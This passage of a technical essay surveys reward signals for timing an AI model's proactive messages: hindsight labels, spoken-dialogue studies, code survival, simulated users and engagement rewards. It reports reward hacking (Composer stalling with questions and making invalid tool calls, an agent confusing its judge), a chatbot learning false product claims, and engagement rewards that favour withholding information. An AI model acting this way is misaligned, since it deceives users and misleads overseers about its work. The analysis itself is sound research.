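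All the judgements in PITCH are hindsight labels, because participants placed the messages after the conversation was over, knowing what had happened. A reward model that reads the whole transcript could learn to reproduce these labels well, but the policy has to act without seeing what comes next. This mismatch doesn't make the reward invalid, because in reinforcement learning the policy learns what earns the most on average across all the ways a situation can continue. But the reward model's accuracy doesn't predict how well the assistant will time its messages.

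Wang and colleagues point out another limit of hindsight labels. A message sent live would have changed the rest of the conversation, but participants judged where it would fit into a conversation that had gone ahead without it. They also judged one message at a time, so the labels don't capture how a message in the evening affects whether another would be welcome in the morning.

### From a window to preference pairs

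A window can supply pairs that compare one message at two moments. Suppose the coding assistant has repaired the failing test and could offer to write another one. The next day, the user looks at a record of the evening and marks when the offer would have been welcome:

| Time | What the assistant could see | The user's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | The test passes, and the user writes "let me read the change first" | Too early |
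| 5:10 | The user has finished reading and pauses | Acceptable |
| 5:20 | The user commits the change | Ideal |
| 5:30 | The user looks through a list of open tasks | Acceptable |
| 5:40 | The user is writing code for another task | Too late |

These five moments give ten pairs. Six compare a moment inside the window with one outside it, and two compare the ideal moment with another acceptable one. Developers should leave out the other two, 5:10 against 5:30 and 5:00 against 5:40, because the marks don't rank them. If the user could have answered "do not surface" and didn't, each moment in the window also gives a pair in which making the offer then ranks above never making it.

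Some of these pairs depend on information that the assistant didn't have at the time:

| Preferred | Rejected | Could a live policy have told them apart? |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20 | 5:00 | Yes. At 5:00 the user had just asked for time to read. |
| 5:30 | 5:40 | Partly. At 5:40 the assistant could see that the user was busy, but at 5:30 it couldn't know how soon that would happen. |
| 5:20 | 5:10 | No. At 5:10 the user might have been about to commit the change or about to go home. |

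The last pair can train the reward model to prefer the wrong time even if the user's marks are accurate. Imagine 100 evenings that look identical up to 5:10. On 70 of them the user commits the change at 5:20, and on the other 30 the user leaves before then. An offer is worth 3 at 5:10. At 5:20 it is worth 4 if the user is still there and 0 if not. In hindsight, 5:20 was better on 70 evenings and 5:10 on 30, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on these pairs scores waiting about 0.85 higher than sending at once. But waiting is worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, which is less than 3, so the assistant should send the offer at 5:10.

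The pairs don't record the size of each difference. Waiting gains 1 on most evenings and loses 3 on the others, but each evening counts as one vote. Developers could show a judge only the events up to the earlier moment and drop the pairs the judge can't rank. In this example, that would remove the false preference for waiting, but it wouldn't show that sending is better.

Asking for ratings keeps more of the information. In *FLUID* (2026), a study of assistants that guide people through physical tasks, three researchers rated from 0 to 10 how appropriate the same utterance would be at different moments. *FLUID* uses a timing score that peaks at a preferred time and falls off on either side, and it fits the penalty for early and late messages to those ratings. If the user in the example rated the offer 3 at 5:10, and 4 or 0 at 5:20 depending on the evening, the average ratings would be 3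 and 2.8, and the assistant would learn the right choice. However, one person's 3 may be another's 5, and ratings from three researchers can't show how much ordinary users vary.

### Pairs from spoken conversations

Spoken conversation has produced far larger timing datasets, because recordings contain exact times and a program can detect when one speaker talks over another. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations between members of the public and Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. People could talk to it about anything they liked. The researchers transcribed the conversations with a timestamp for every word, discarded the users' audio for privacy, and later recreated the users' side with a synthetic voice that kept the original timing.

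A language model, Mistral Large 2, then rated each of Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, instruction following and tone, and checked whether Moshi had interrupted or failed to answer. Because language models can't always judge timing reliably, the researchers also used a program to find interruptions and long silences. They used the faulty behaviour as the rejected example in a preference pair.

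How they made the preferred half depended on the fault:

- If the content was wrong or unsafe, Mistral wrote a better reply.
- If Moshi had interrupted, they moved the reply to after the user had finished, and kept the words if they were adequate.
- If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral wrote an answer to follow the user's words.

This produced 154,301 pairs with different contexts. The fault was only in the timing in 57% of pairs, only in the content in 20%, and in both in 23%. The conversations came from people, but the preferences came from Mistral and from fixed rules about interruptions and silence.

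The researchers trained Moshi on different parts of the data with a version of direct preference optimisation. "Reply length" in the table is the number of words Moshi produces before reaching 20 padding tokens, which fill the gaps between words. It rises when Moshi talks longer or leaves fewer gaps.

| Training data | Pairs | Questions answered correctly | Safety score | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
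| None | 0 | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silences | 88,400 | 39.6% | 76.6% | 87.0 |
| All pairs | 154,301 | 39.8% | 77.8% | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

Timing pairs improved Moshi's answers more than content pairs did. This may be because the silence pairs compared giving no answer with giving a new one written by a stronger model, so they also taught content, and because there were more than twice as many of them. Only the interruption pairs come close to comparing the same words at two moments, and they had little effect.

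The silence pairs also made Moshi talk far more. In every pair, speaking was better than staying silent, so the data couldn't teach the model when to stay silent. Adding interruption pairs barely changed the reply length, which went from 88.5 to 87.0, although Wu and colleagues suggest that these pairs moderated the increase. Reply length fell to 51.4 in the final mix, where pairs with only a silence fault made up about 10% of the data instead of 47%, but this was still two and a half times its original value.

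A developer who collected only cases where a user needed a message after a finished task and didn't get one, and always labelled sending a message as the better choice, could expect a similar result. The data must also include cases where silence was right. The study doesn't report how often the trained models interrupted or how quickly they answered. Its benchmarks measured answers and safety, and its human raters judged coherence, engagement and relevance from transcripts. The results therefore show that timing pairs change behaviour, but not that they improve timing.

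### Rewarding the moment separately from the words

Penalizing everything an assistant did when its message came late can teach it to say nothing. Suppose the assistant sends a warning at noon that the user wanted at nine. Making that whole sequence less likely also makes the warning less likely. *HiPLEX* (2026), which trains speech models, penalizes the waiting instead, so that the model learns to wait less. One of its rewards stays slightly above zero for a late reply but drops to −0.5 for no reply. It treats speaking too early as a separate error.

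Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train timing apart from content. Their method, DuplexPO, takes short stretches of recorded human conversation around a moment when someone spoke. The model generates several continuations of each stretch, and the reward for starting to speak depends on how far the start is from the human's:

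reward = exp(−τ² / (2σ²))

where τ is the difference in time and σ sets how quickly the reward falls, with different values for early and late starts. With σ at half a second, for example, a start half a second off earns 0.61 and one a full second off earns 0.14. For messages after a task, σ might be an hour.

This reward needs no annotators, and according to the paper, the model's turn-taking improved while its reasoning stayed about as good as before. But a recording shows only when a person spoke, not which other moments would have been just as good, so the target is again a single moment, with a tolerance that the developers choose.

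A model can also be good at taking turns without knowing when a message is needed. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) describes tests of Moshi and a related model, PersonaPlex, in four configurations. The models were more likely to start speaking when the user addressed them directly or paused. When the user said something false or mentioned a hazard, the share of trials in which the models started speaking within four seconds differed from the neutral case by at most 6 percentage points. An assistant that had learned to respond only to direct address and pauses would have little to guide it after a task, when the user has usually stopped addressing it and a pause may last all night.

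A slow system can also seem restrained. In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) played speech systems 300 pauses at which a human listener had stayed silent. Grok Voice almost never stayed silent. It started talking during only 7% of the pauses, but at 86% of them its words arrived after the person had started speaking again. Like the other commercial systems in the main test, it ran with a detector that requested a reply whenever speech stopped. PersonaPlex and Moshi, which had no such detector, stayed silent at 22% and 39% of the pauses. A timing test therefore has to record whether the assistant eventually spoke as well as whether it spoke too soon.

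### A reward model for live speech

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained a model to judge both content and timing from audio. The model receives the two speakers' audio on separate tracks and writes one analysis of whether the content made sense and another of whether the turn-taking worked. It then scores the interaction 1 or 0, giving a 1 only if both are acceptable.

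Most of the training data was synthetic: 6,361 dialogues, some scripted to run smoothly and others to contain particular faults, such as an assistant that mistakes a pause for the end of a turn. They added 389 real dialogues labelled by experts. The reward model's accuracy depended heavily on where the test dialogues came from:

| Test dialogues | Number | Reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
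| Synthetic, like the training data | 273 | 98.5% | 56.0% |
| Synthetic, from other sources | 233 | 96.1% | 57.1% |
| Two people | 53 | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| A person and an AI | 44 | 77.3% | 68.2% |

The last row matters most for an assistant. There, the reward model judged 34 of 44 dialogues correctly, compared with only 25 when it was trained without real dialogues. A few hundred real examples therefore made more difference than the near-perfect synthetic scores would suggest. The reward model's lead over GPT-4o was only four dialogues, which could be chance in such a small test. GPT-4o did better on conversations between two people, but its accuracy may partly reflect how few faults those conversations contained, because in a separate test it labelled most faulty interactions as correct.

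The single score also discards useful information. A correct warning at a bad moment and a false warning at a good moment both get 0, although the first needs a delay and the second different words. If every response the policy tries has a fault, all of them score 0 and the policy learns nothing, as happened in *CoPlay* when every sample was silent. Chen and colleagues recognise this and suggest scoring content and timing separately. They haven't yet used the reward model to train a speaking model, so its value as a reward is untested.

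### Training on opportunity windows

In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) trained an agent directly on windows. The agent follows a conversation between a professional and a client and proposes actions in the professional's software, such as opening the customer's account. This evidence also comes from the middle of a task.

A language model reads the whole conversation, including later turns, and marks at each turn which actions would help and whether enough is known to carry them out. The turns at which an action is ready form its opportunity window. The researchers annotated 7,042 customer-support conversations and 968 conversations about home loans this way. They chose reinforcement learning because training a model to imitate one exact turn would penalise other turns that were just as good.

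Ding and colleagues also tested whether the annotator needed to see later turns. With those turns visible, its windows covered 87.1% of the actions that the human agents took, compared with 78.6% without them. The share of its windows that marked actions that never happened was also lower, at 47.2% compared with 58.1%. They conclude that the later turns are necessary for reliable annotation.

The test's design partly favours that conclusion, because an annotator that can see what the agent did will match it better. The windows also leave little room for acting early. The window opened in the same turn the human agent acted for 44% of the actions, and at least two turns earlier for only 25%. An agent trained on these labels may learn more about when professionals usually act than about when they would have welcomed a proposal.

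The timing measure doesn't penalize actions proposed too early. It is the share of proposed actions that come no later than the end of their window, so a proposal at turn 1 gets full credit even if the window runs from turn 20 to turn 25. A separate false-trigger rate gives the share of actions marked ready that fall outside the annotator's windows. Several of the rewards combine a measure of whether the actions match the annotations with a language model's scores for how proactive the agent was.

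In customer support, the most balanced of these rewards raised the timing measure from about 0.17 to 0.25. But the false-trigger rate also rose, from about 4% to 11%, and the share of proposals the agent marked as ready rose from 33% to 52%. Much of the apparent gain in timing could therefore come from the agent acting sooner and more often. After repairing a test, an agent with the same incentive would offer the next piece of work before the user had read the change.

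One version of the reward avoided this trade-off on the home-loan conversations. It used the average match between the agent's actions and the annotations, whereas the customer-support version used only the best match at each turn. The timing measure rose by 44% and the false-trigger rate fell by 17%. With an average, every poor proposal lowers the reward, so the agent can't make up for several bad ones with a single good one. This version would still benefit from an explicit penalty for acting before the window opens, since models deciding live in PITCH acted too early far more often than too late.

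## Using what happens after the task as a delayed signal

The labels described so far come from users' immediate reactions or from people researchers asked to give a judgement. A finished task also has later consequences, which developers can observe without asking anyone. A week after the assistant fixed the failing test, the fix may still be in the code, a colleague may have rewritten it, or the user may have come back to complain.

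Cursor uses such events to evaluate its coding agent. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's project after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next messages for signs of satisfaction. Each of these events can have causes other than the quality of the work, and some users never produce them:

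| Later event | What it suggests | What else could cause it | Who never produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit survives | The edit was good | Nobody checked it or needed to touch that file | Users who only wanted an explanation |
| The user returns to complain | The work was faulty | A colleague's change broke it, or the user changed their mind | Users who fix it themselves or give up on the tool |
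| Someone redoes the work | The work was poor | The project needed something new | Users without the time or skill to redo it |

### What survival and complaints measure

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users committed 59.4% of the code that agents wrote and deleted most of the rest before committing. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where user and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that users who leave everything to the agent may check its code less. The sessions where the agent wrote practically everything also introduced about three times as many security flaws per committed line as the shared ones. Rewarding code for surviving could therefore favour code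 that nobody has checked.

Code can also change for good reasons. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines written by people and agents after 215 open-source projects had accepted them. Of the later changes to agents' code, only 35.6% were meant to fix bugs, while 38.3% were improvements or new features. In predicting which files containing agents' code would change, a model given only a file's size and recent history did better than one given the code. Survival thus depends a good deal on which file an edit is in, and a reward based on survival would partly score the assistant for working in files that rarely change.

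The length of observation matters too. Half of the line changes in that study came more than 40 days after the project accepted the code, so a check after one week would miss most of them. Code that nobody has changed when observation ends is "censored", meaning that we don't know whether it will change later. Suppose 50 edits are 60 days old and 20 of them have changed, while another 50 date from yesterday and one has changed. Pooling all 100 edits gives a survival rate of 79%, but only 30 of the 50 older edits, or 60%, survived 60 days. Cursor's fixed intervals avoid this error by comparing edits of the same age.

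Complaints are an imperfect signal too. Heule and Katz call a user who moves on to the next feature "a strong signal the agent did its job", and treat a pasted error report as a reliable sign that it didn't. *Learning through Discernment*, however, did not count moving on as a verdict either way. An error report the next morning may also be about the colleague's change rather than the repair. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports mixed results from using complaints in ordinary chat logs to improve a model, even when a stronger model supplied the better answers.

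Some users leave without complaining. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Their logs can miss sessions that users abandoned. If the missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored 0, the average would be 58.6.

Wang and colleagues, whose work on clicks and copies came up earlier, write this problem as a product. For complaints, their formula becomes

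complaint = dissatisfied × speaks up

where each term is 1 or 0. Suppose 6% of users complain about a repair. Perhaps 20% are dissatisfied and three in ten of those speak up, or perhaps 10% are dissatisfied and six in ten speak up. Among the users who say nothing, 15% are dissatisfied in the first case and 4% in the second, although the logs look the same. Wang and colleagues prove that their method of sorting such cases into hidden groups is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, which is hard to verify when users never reveal what they thought. Their experiments used ordinary rating datasets in which the researchers had hidden some of the labels.

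### One outcome for many actions

Even a perfectly reliable outcome doesn't identify the action that caused it. Reinforcement learning usually assigns each action the discounted return, which adds up the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the assistant repairs the test at step 1 and makes an unwanted offer at step 2, which the user ignores. The repair is still in place a week later, so developers record a reward of 1 at step 3. With a discount factor γ of 1, the repair and the offer both get a return of 1. With γ at 0.8, the repair gets 0.64 and the offer gets 0.8, so the offer earns more credit only because it came later.

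Training can correct this by comparing many sessions with and without an offer. If the repair survives equally often in both groups, the offer's advantage averages to zero. The assistant then has no reason to make the offer or to stop making it, because the code's survival can't show whether the offer annoyed anyone.

Given enough data, complaints might show that an offer was unwanted. If an unwanted offer raises the share of users who complain from 10% to 15%, developers need about 700 sessions with the offer and 700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As with acceptance logs, the assistant has to decide partly at random whether to make the offer.

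The discount factor γ needs care when an assistant can wait. With 90 checks between evening and morning and γ at 0.8 per check, a reward in the morning is worth about two billionths of its value the evening before, so the assistant would in effect ignore it. For the reward to keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.992 per check.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to assign credit more precisely. A single run of its agent can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step barely affects the final reward. For a faulty step, the developers insert a short hint into the model's context, such as a list of the tools that actually exist, which changes the probabilities of the words the model might produce. They then train the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that step only. Cursor applied this to coding style and communication as well as to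 tool errors. A hint such as "the user has asked for no further suggestions" could work in the same way. But the method requires knowing which step was wrong, and for an unwanted offer that is usually unknown.

### Simulating the conversation that follows

With a real user, developers see only what follows the one reply the assistant gave, but in a simulation they can return to the same moment, try two replies and compare the results. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) train a model this way in *CollabLLM*, though their evidence comes from the middle of tasks.

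They start with a user's goal, which the assistant can't see, and a conversation so far. The assistant proposes a reply, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the "multiturn-aware reward":

MR(reply) = average over simulated continuations of R(conversation so far + reply + continuation)

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

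Task success compares the result with a known solution, such as the article the user was supposed to end up with. The token term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one case, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code based on several wrong guesses about what the user wants, while another asks about those points first. Both replies score zero on immediate task success, because the first is wrong and the second contains no solution. The second scores much higher when judged after two or three simulated turns, because the answers to its questions lead to correct code.

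Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards and compared it with the untrained model and with one that they had merely prompted to ask questions. The best-known variant of the training, an online form of direct preference optimisation, gave these results in simulated conversations, all on scales from 0 to 100:

| | Task score: untrained | Prompted | Trained | Interactivity: untrained | Prompted | Trained |
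|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Task scores rose by 2 to 4 points over the prompted model, and interactivity by 14 to 30. The conversations also became shorter.

In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. This is better evidence than the simulations because real people did the writing. But every participant had to take at least eight turns, so an assistant couldn't score better by finishing sooner and stopping.

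The training also made the model ask more needless questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%, and in 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given.

This reward, if applied unchanged after a task, could favour offers of further help whether or not they benefit the user. Once the test passes, task success is the same whether the assistant stops or continues, so only the token penalty and the interactivity rating differ. If an offer adds 0.05 to the penalty and 0.2 to the rating, it scores 0.15 higher than stopping, even if the user gains nothing. Developers would need to simulate some users who need further help and others who don't, and to drop or replace the interactivity rating.

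### Whether simulated users react like real ones

A simulated future is only useful if the simulated user objects to the same things as a real one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this on 89 recorded coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. It replayed each session with two new agents, one told to repeat the actions that had drawn objections and the other told to avoid them. A realistic simulated user should object less to the second agent.

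The score for each replay combined success with the effort required of the user:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

The message counts exclude the opening request. If the real user had to send three more messages and the simulated user needs only one, a fully successful replay scores 4/2 = 2.

A language model given only the user's goals, much like the simulator in CollabLLM, favoured the more careful agent in 55.1% of comparisons, which could be chance. It tended to state all its requirements at the start, which left the agents little room to differ. Kim and colleagues built a simulator that also tracks what led the real user to make each request and what would satisfy them. It favoured the careful agent in 66.3% of comparisons, well above chance.

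Simulated users also asked for extra work that the real ones hadn't, such as another round of checks. This happened at least once in 64% of replays with the goals-only simulator and 52% with the new one. A simulated user who tends to want more work will make offers of more work after a task look welcome, and an assistant trained on those reactions will learn to offer too much.

### Counting the user's effort

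Simulation also lets developers weigh the value of a result against the work it requires from the user. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) call this work "user engagement" and measure it by the number of actions that require the user's involvement. Lower is better on this measure, unlike engagement signals based on continued use, which treat more as better. Their evidence also comes from the middle of tasks.

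The obvious reward is

R − w × U

where R is task performance, U is the number of actions that involve the user, and w is the penalty for each one. In their experiments, raising w reduced the demands on users but could also hurt performance, and no setting gave a better trade-off. Yao and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, which guide learning too weakly. A penalty on the whole session leaves the model to work out which contacts were needless, which is the credit problem again.

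They therefore dropped the overall penalty and subtracted a small amount at the turn where the agent involved the user twice in a row. They also penalized using up the available text on thinking without acting. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated examples of GPT-4o planning its questions and revising its guesses.

One of their tests gives the agent up to 15 turns to work out a hidden formula. It can try out numbers by itself, or submit an answer for the user to check. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the results were:

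| Training | Score | Share of actions involving the user |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (UserRL) | 0.53 | 38% |
| Full new method | 0.69 | 21% |
| Without the penalties | 0.72 | 38% |
| Without the added planning examples | 0.47 | 25% |

The penalties nearly halved the user's share of the work and barely affected the score. Most of the performance gain came from the examples. The "user" was a program that checked answers, so the experiment measured how often the agent asked, not how people felt about being asked.

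In a harder test, a language model played the user, and the researchers replaced it with a different model after training. The UserRL agent kept 15% of its training reward, while the agent trained with the new method kept 58%. The UserRL agent had learned to write long answers that confused the first model into giving it credit.

A turn-level penalty would suit the coding assistant because it would lower the reward at the turn where the assistant makes an offer right after its final report, however long the repair had taken. But it would penalise good offers as much as bad ones, so developers would still need some evidence of whether the user wanted the offer.

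### Letting raters see the consequences

Instead of computing a score from the simulated future, developers can show it to a rater. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The problem they address is that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the guess. A confident false claim raises the rating now and causes disappointment later. Put simply, the two kinds of rating estimate

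immediate rating: expected benefit, given what the rater believes after the conversation

hindsight rating: expected benefit, given outcomes simulated without reference to what the assistant said

The assistant can raise the immediate rating by changing the rater's beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight rating only by leading the user to a better decision.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in a simulated shop. It could see a table of three products and their features, but the customer could not. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one gave a utility of 1.

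Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, either straight after the customer's decision or after also learning something about the outcome. For each type of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 preference pairs for training. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B ended up as follows after reinforcement learning:

| Raters judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
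| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Simulating the outcomes with the chatbot's own model, which is much smaller, still gave a utility of 0.12, so the simulation doesn't have to be especially accurate.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was nearly the same, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first version and was 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. Participants rated complete conversations, so this evidence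 is closer to the end of a task, but the conversations contained advice they had asked for.

People who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had talked a customer out of a suitable television, the hindsight rating wouldn't reveal it, and the utility would be 0, the same as when no product was suitable. The same problem arises when an assistant says nothing after a task. To judge that silence fairly, a rater has to see both what happened without a message and what would probably have happened with one.

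### When hindsight asks too much

In the shop, hindsight mostly gave raters facts that the chatbot already had in the table of features, so it was fair to penalize the chatbot for false claims. It would also be fair to penalize the coding assistant if it reported that every test passed without having run them and the user found two failures the next day, because the assistant could have checked.

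Other outcomes depend on events nobody could have foreseen. Suppose that after the repair the assistant can suggest a full run of the project's tests, which takes 5 minutes of the user's time and has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise take up 10 hours. The suggestion saves 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes on average, a net saving of 7 minutes. But if 100 raters each see how a separate case turned out, about 98 will call the suggestion a waste of time. Counting their votes ignores the size of each gain and loss, as it does with hindsight labels for choosing a moment.

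Developers can check whether anything the assistant could see, or could have found out with reasonable effort, distinguished the good outcome from the bad one. If so, hindsight corrects the rating. If not, a rating based on a single outcome partly reflects luck, and developers should simulate many outcomes from the same starting point and average their values. In the example, the average would favour the suggestion by about 7 minutes.

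The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting it off after N steps changes the estimated difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.8, simulating 20 steps ahead keeps the error below 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the same 20 steps guarantee only that the error is below 81, which is too loose to be useful. A short simulation therefore guarantees little about accuracy when distant events matter.

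### Training Composer on live reactions

Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on the reactions of real users rather than simulated ones. Jackson and colleagues described the method in March 2026. The training cycle resembles the one for Cursor's completion model, but each round uses billions of tokens of interactions, includes standard tests before release, and takes about five hours.

In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that persisted rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users by itself. The post gives no sample size or margin of error. If the changes are relative and 60% of edits persisted before, the gain is about 1.4 percentage points. An agent can also improve both measures by attempting fewer difficult edits, and Composer once learned to do something similar.

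Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues found that it had started to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. They don't publish the reward, but a simplified version shows how this can happen. Say an edit earns 1 if it persists and −1 if it doesn't, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of persisting has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is better. If the answer doesn't improve the odds, asking again is still better. According to the post, the incentive "never reverses", and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

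Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and stabilised the behaviour by changing the reward, but doesn't say what it changed. In the simplified version, a penalty of 0.3 per question would be enough, because a useless question would then be worth less than the risky edit (−0.3 against −0.2). A question that raised the odds to 70% would still be worthwhile, since the edit would then be worth 0.4, leaving 0.1 after the penalty.

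An earlier loophole arose because Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating examples with invalid calls as negative examples.

Both failures are relevant to scoring silence. Cursor's code completion model could safely get 0 for showing nothing, because the user had requested nothing and could keep typing. Composer's users had requested an edit, so a response without one had a downside that the reward left out. After a task, silence can be harmless or can leave a serious problem unmentioned, and a fixed score of 0 treats both cases the same. Dropping sessions in which the user never returned would be a similar mistake to discarding the broken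 calls, because an assistant that drove dissatisfied users away would never receive their bad ratings.

Longer delays also conflict with Cursor's fast cycle. Composer now gets feedback within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as users come back to judge complete pieces of work. As with the completion model, the data should come from the current version or one very close to it. At one release every five hours, an outcome measured after a week would come from a model about 34 versions old. Rather than wait, developers could train a reward model to predict the one-week outcome from what the assistant could see when it acted, and use the predictions to score the current version immediately. They would have to keep checking the predictions against real outcomes, since a new version may behave in ways the old data doesn't cover.

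## Rewards that favour keeping the user in the conversation

Developers who reward engagement treat continued use as a sign of quality. Within minutes, they can see whether the user wrote back, how many messages followed and how long the session lasted. These signals are available for every conversation, without anyone having to rate it. After a finished task, however, less engagement tends to be the better sign, because people who have what they need usually stop writing.

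Suppose the assistant fixes a failing test for each of 100 users (the numbers are invented). If it reports the fix and stops, 5 users write back with a new request. If it adds "Shall I write another test?", 15 say yes, 25 say no and 60 don't answer.

| | Report and stop | Report and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Users who write back | 5 | 40 |
| Average reward if any reply earns 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average reward under Cursor's simplified scheme | 0 | −0.10 |

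A reward that counts replies scores asking eight times as high as stopping, although 85 of the 100 users didn't take up the offer. The 25 refusals add more to the reward than the 15 acceptances. Rewarding acceptance is also flawed, but it at least counts a refusal as a failure. With β at 0.1, the reward gap of 0.35 would lead an assistant that began by asking half the time to ask 97% of the time.

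Rewarding replies also favours withholding information. Suppose a test breaks overnight and the assistant writes the next morning, "Your colleague's change broke the test. Renaming one variable fixes it." The user can act on that without answering, so the message may receive no reward. Almost everyone would reply to "Something happened to your test last night. Want to know what?" Rewarding the number of messages or minutes has a similar effect during the task, since an assistant that repairs half the problem and waits for the user to ask about the rest receives more reward than one that repairs everything at once.

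### How Chai rewarded longer conversations

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company built a reward from engagement. They assume that people who find a chatbot's messages captivating will talk to it longer and return more often. Their evidence covers whole social conversations, which have no task to finish.

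Their main label needs no annotator:

label = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the chatbot's message, otherwise 0

In an example conversation, the chatbot tells a joke, then gives a helpful answer. The user writes "Thanks, bye" and the chatbot replies "Good night!" With K at 1, only "Good night!" gets a 0. With K at 2, the helpful answer gets a 0 too, because only one message from the user followed it. In either case, a goodbye gets a 0 if the user then leaves. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 lengthened conversations more than K = 1, and that higher values didn't lengthen them further.

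The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict the label from the latest part of the conversation. On each of the chatbot's turns, a larger model generated four candidate messages and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. This method leaves the chatbot itself unchanged and can only select messages it might have sent anyway, but it can still change behaviour a good deal. If one in ten of the chatbot's goodbyes contained a hook to keep the user talking, and the reward model always scored those goodbyes highest, choosing the best of four would raise the share to 34%. Choosing the best of 16, which the researchers also tried, would raise it to 81%.

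They also trained reward models on a different label. Users could press a button to get another version of a message, and pressing it counted as a sign that the message was bad. In a 30-day live test with separate groups of new users, the reward models had these effects compared with using none:

| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Share of messages regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
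|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All the changes are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best result raises that to 13%. The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so rewarding conversation length alone would be a poor choice even for a company that only wanted people to come back. If the published margins are standard errors, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

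Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed each reply by a second, conversations became 3% shorter. They did not measure whether people were better off for talking longer. A longer chat may well be what the user of an entertainment app wants, but someone who asks a coding assistant to fix a test is there to get it fixed.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

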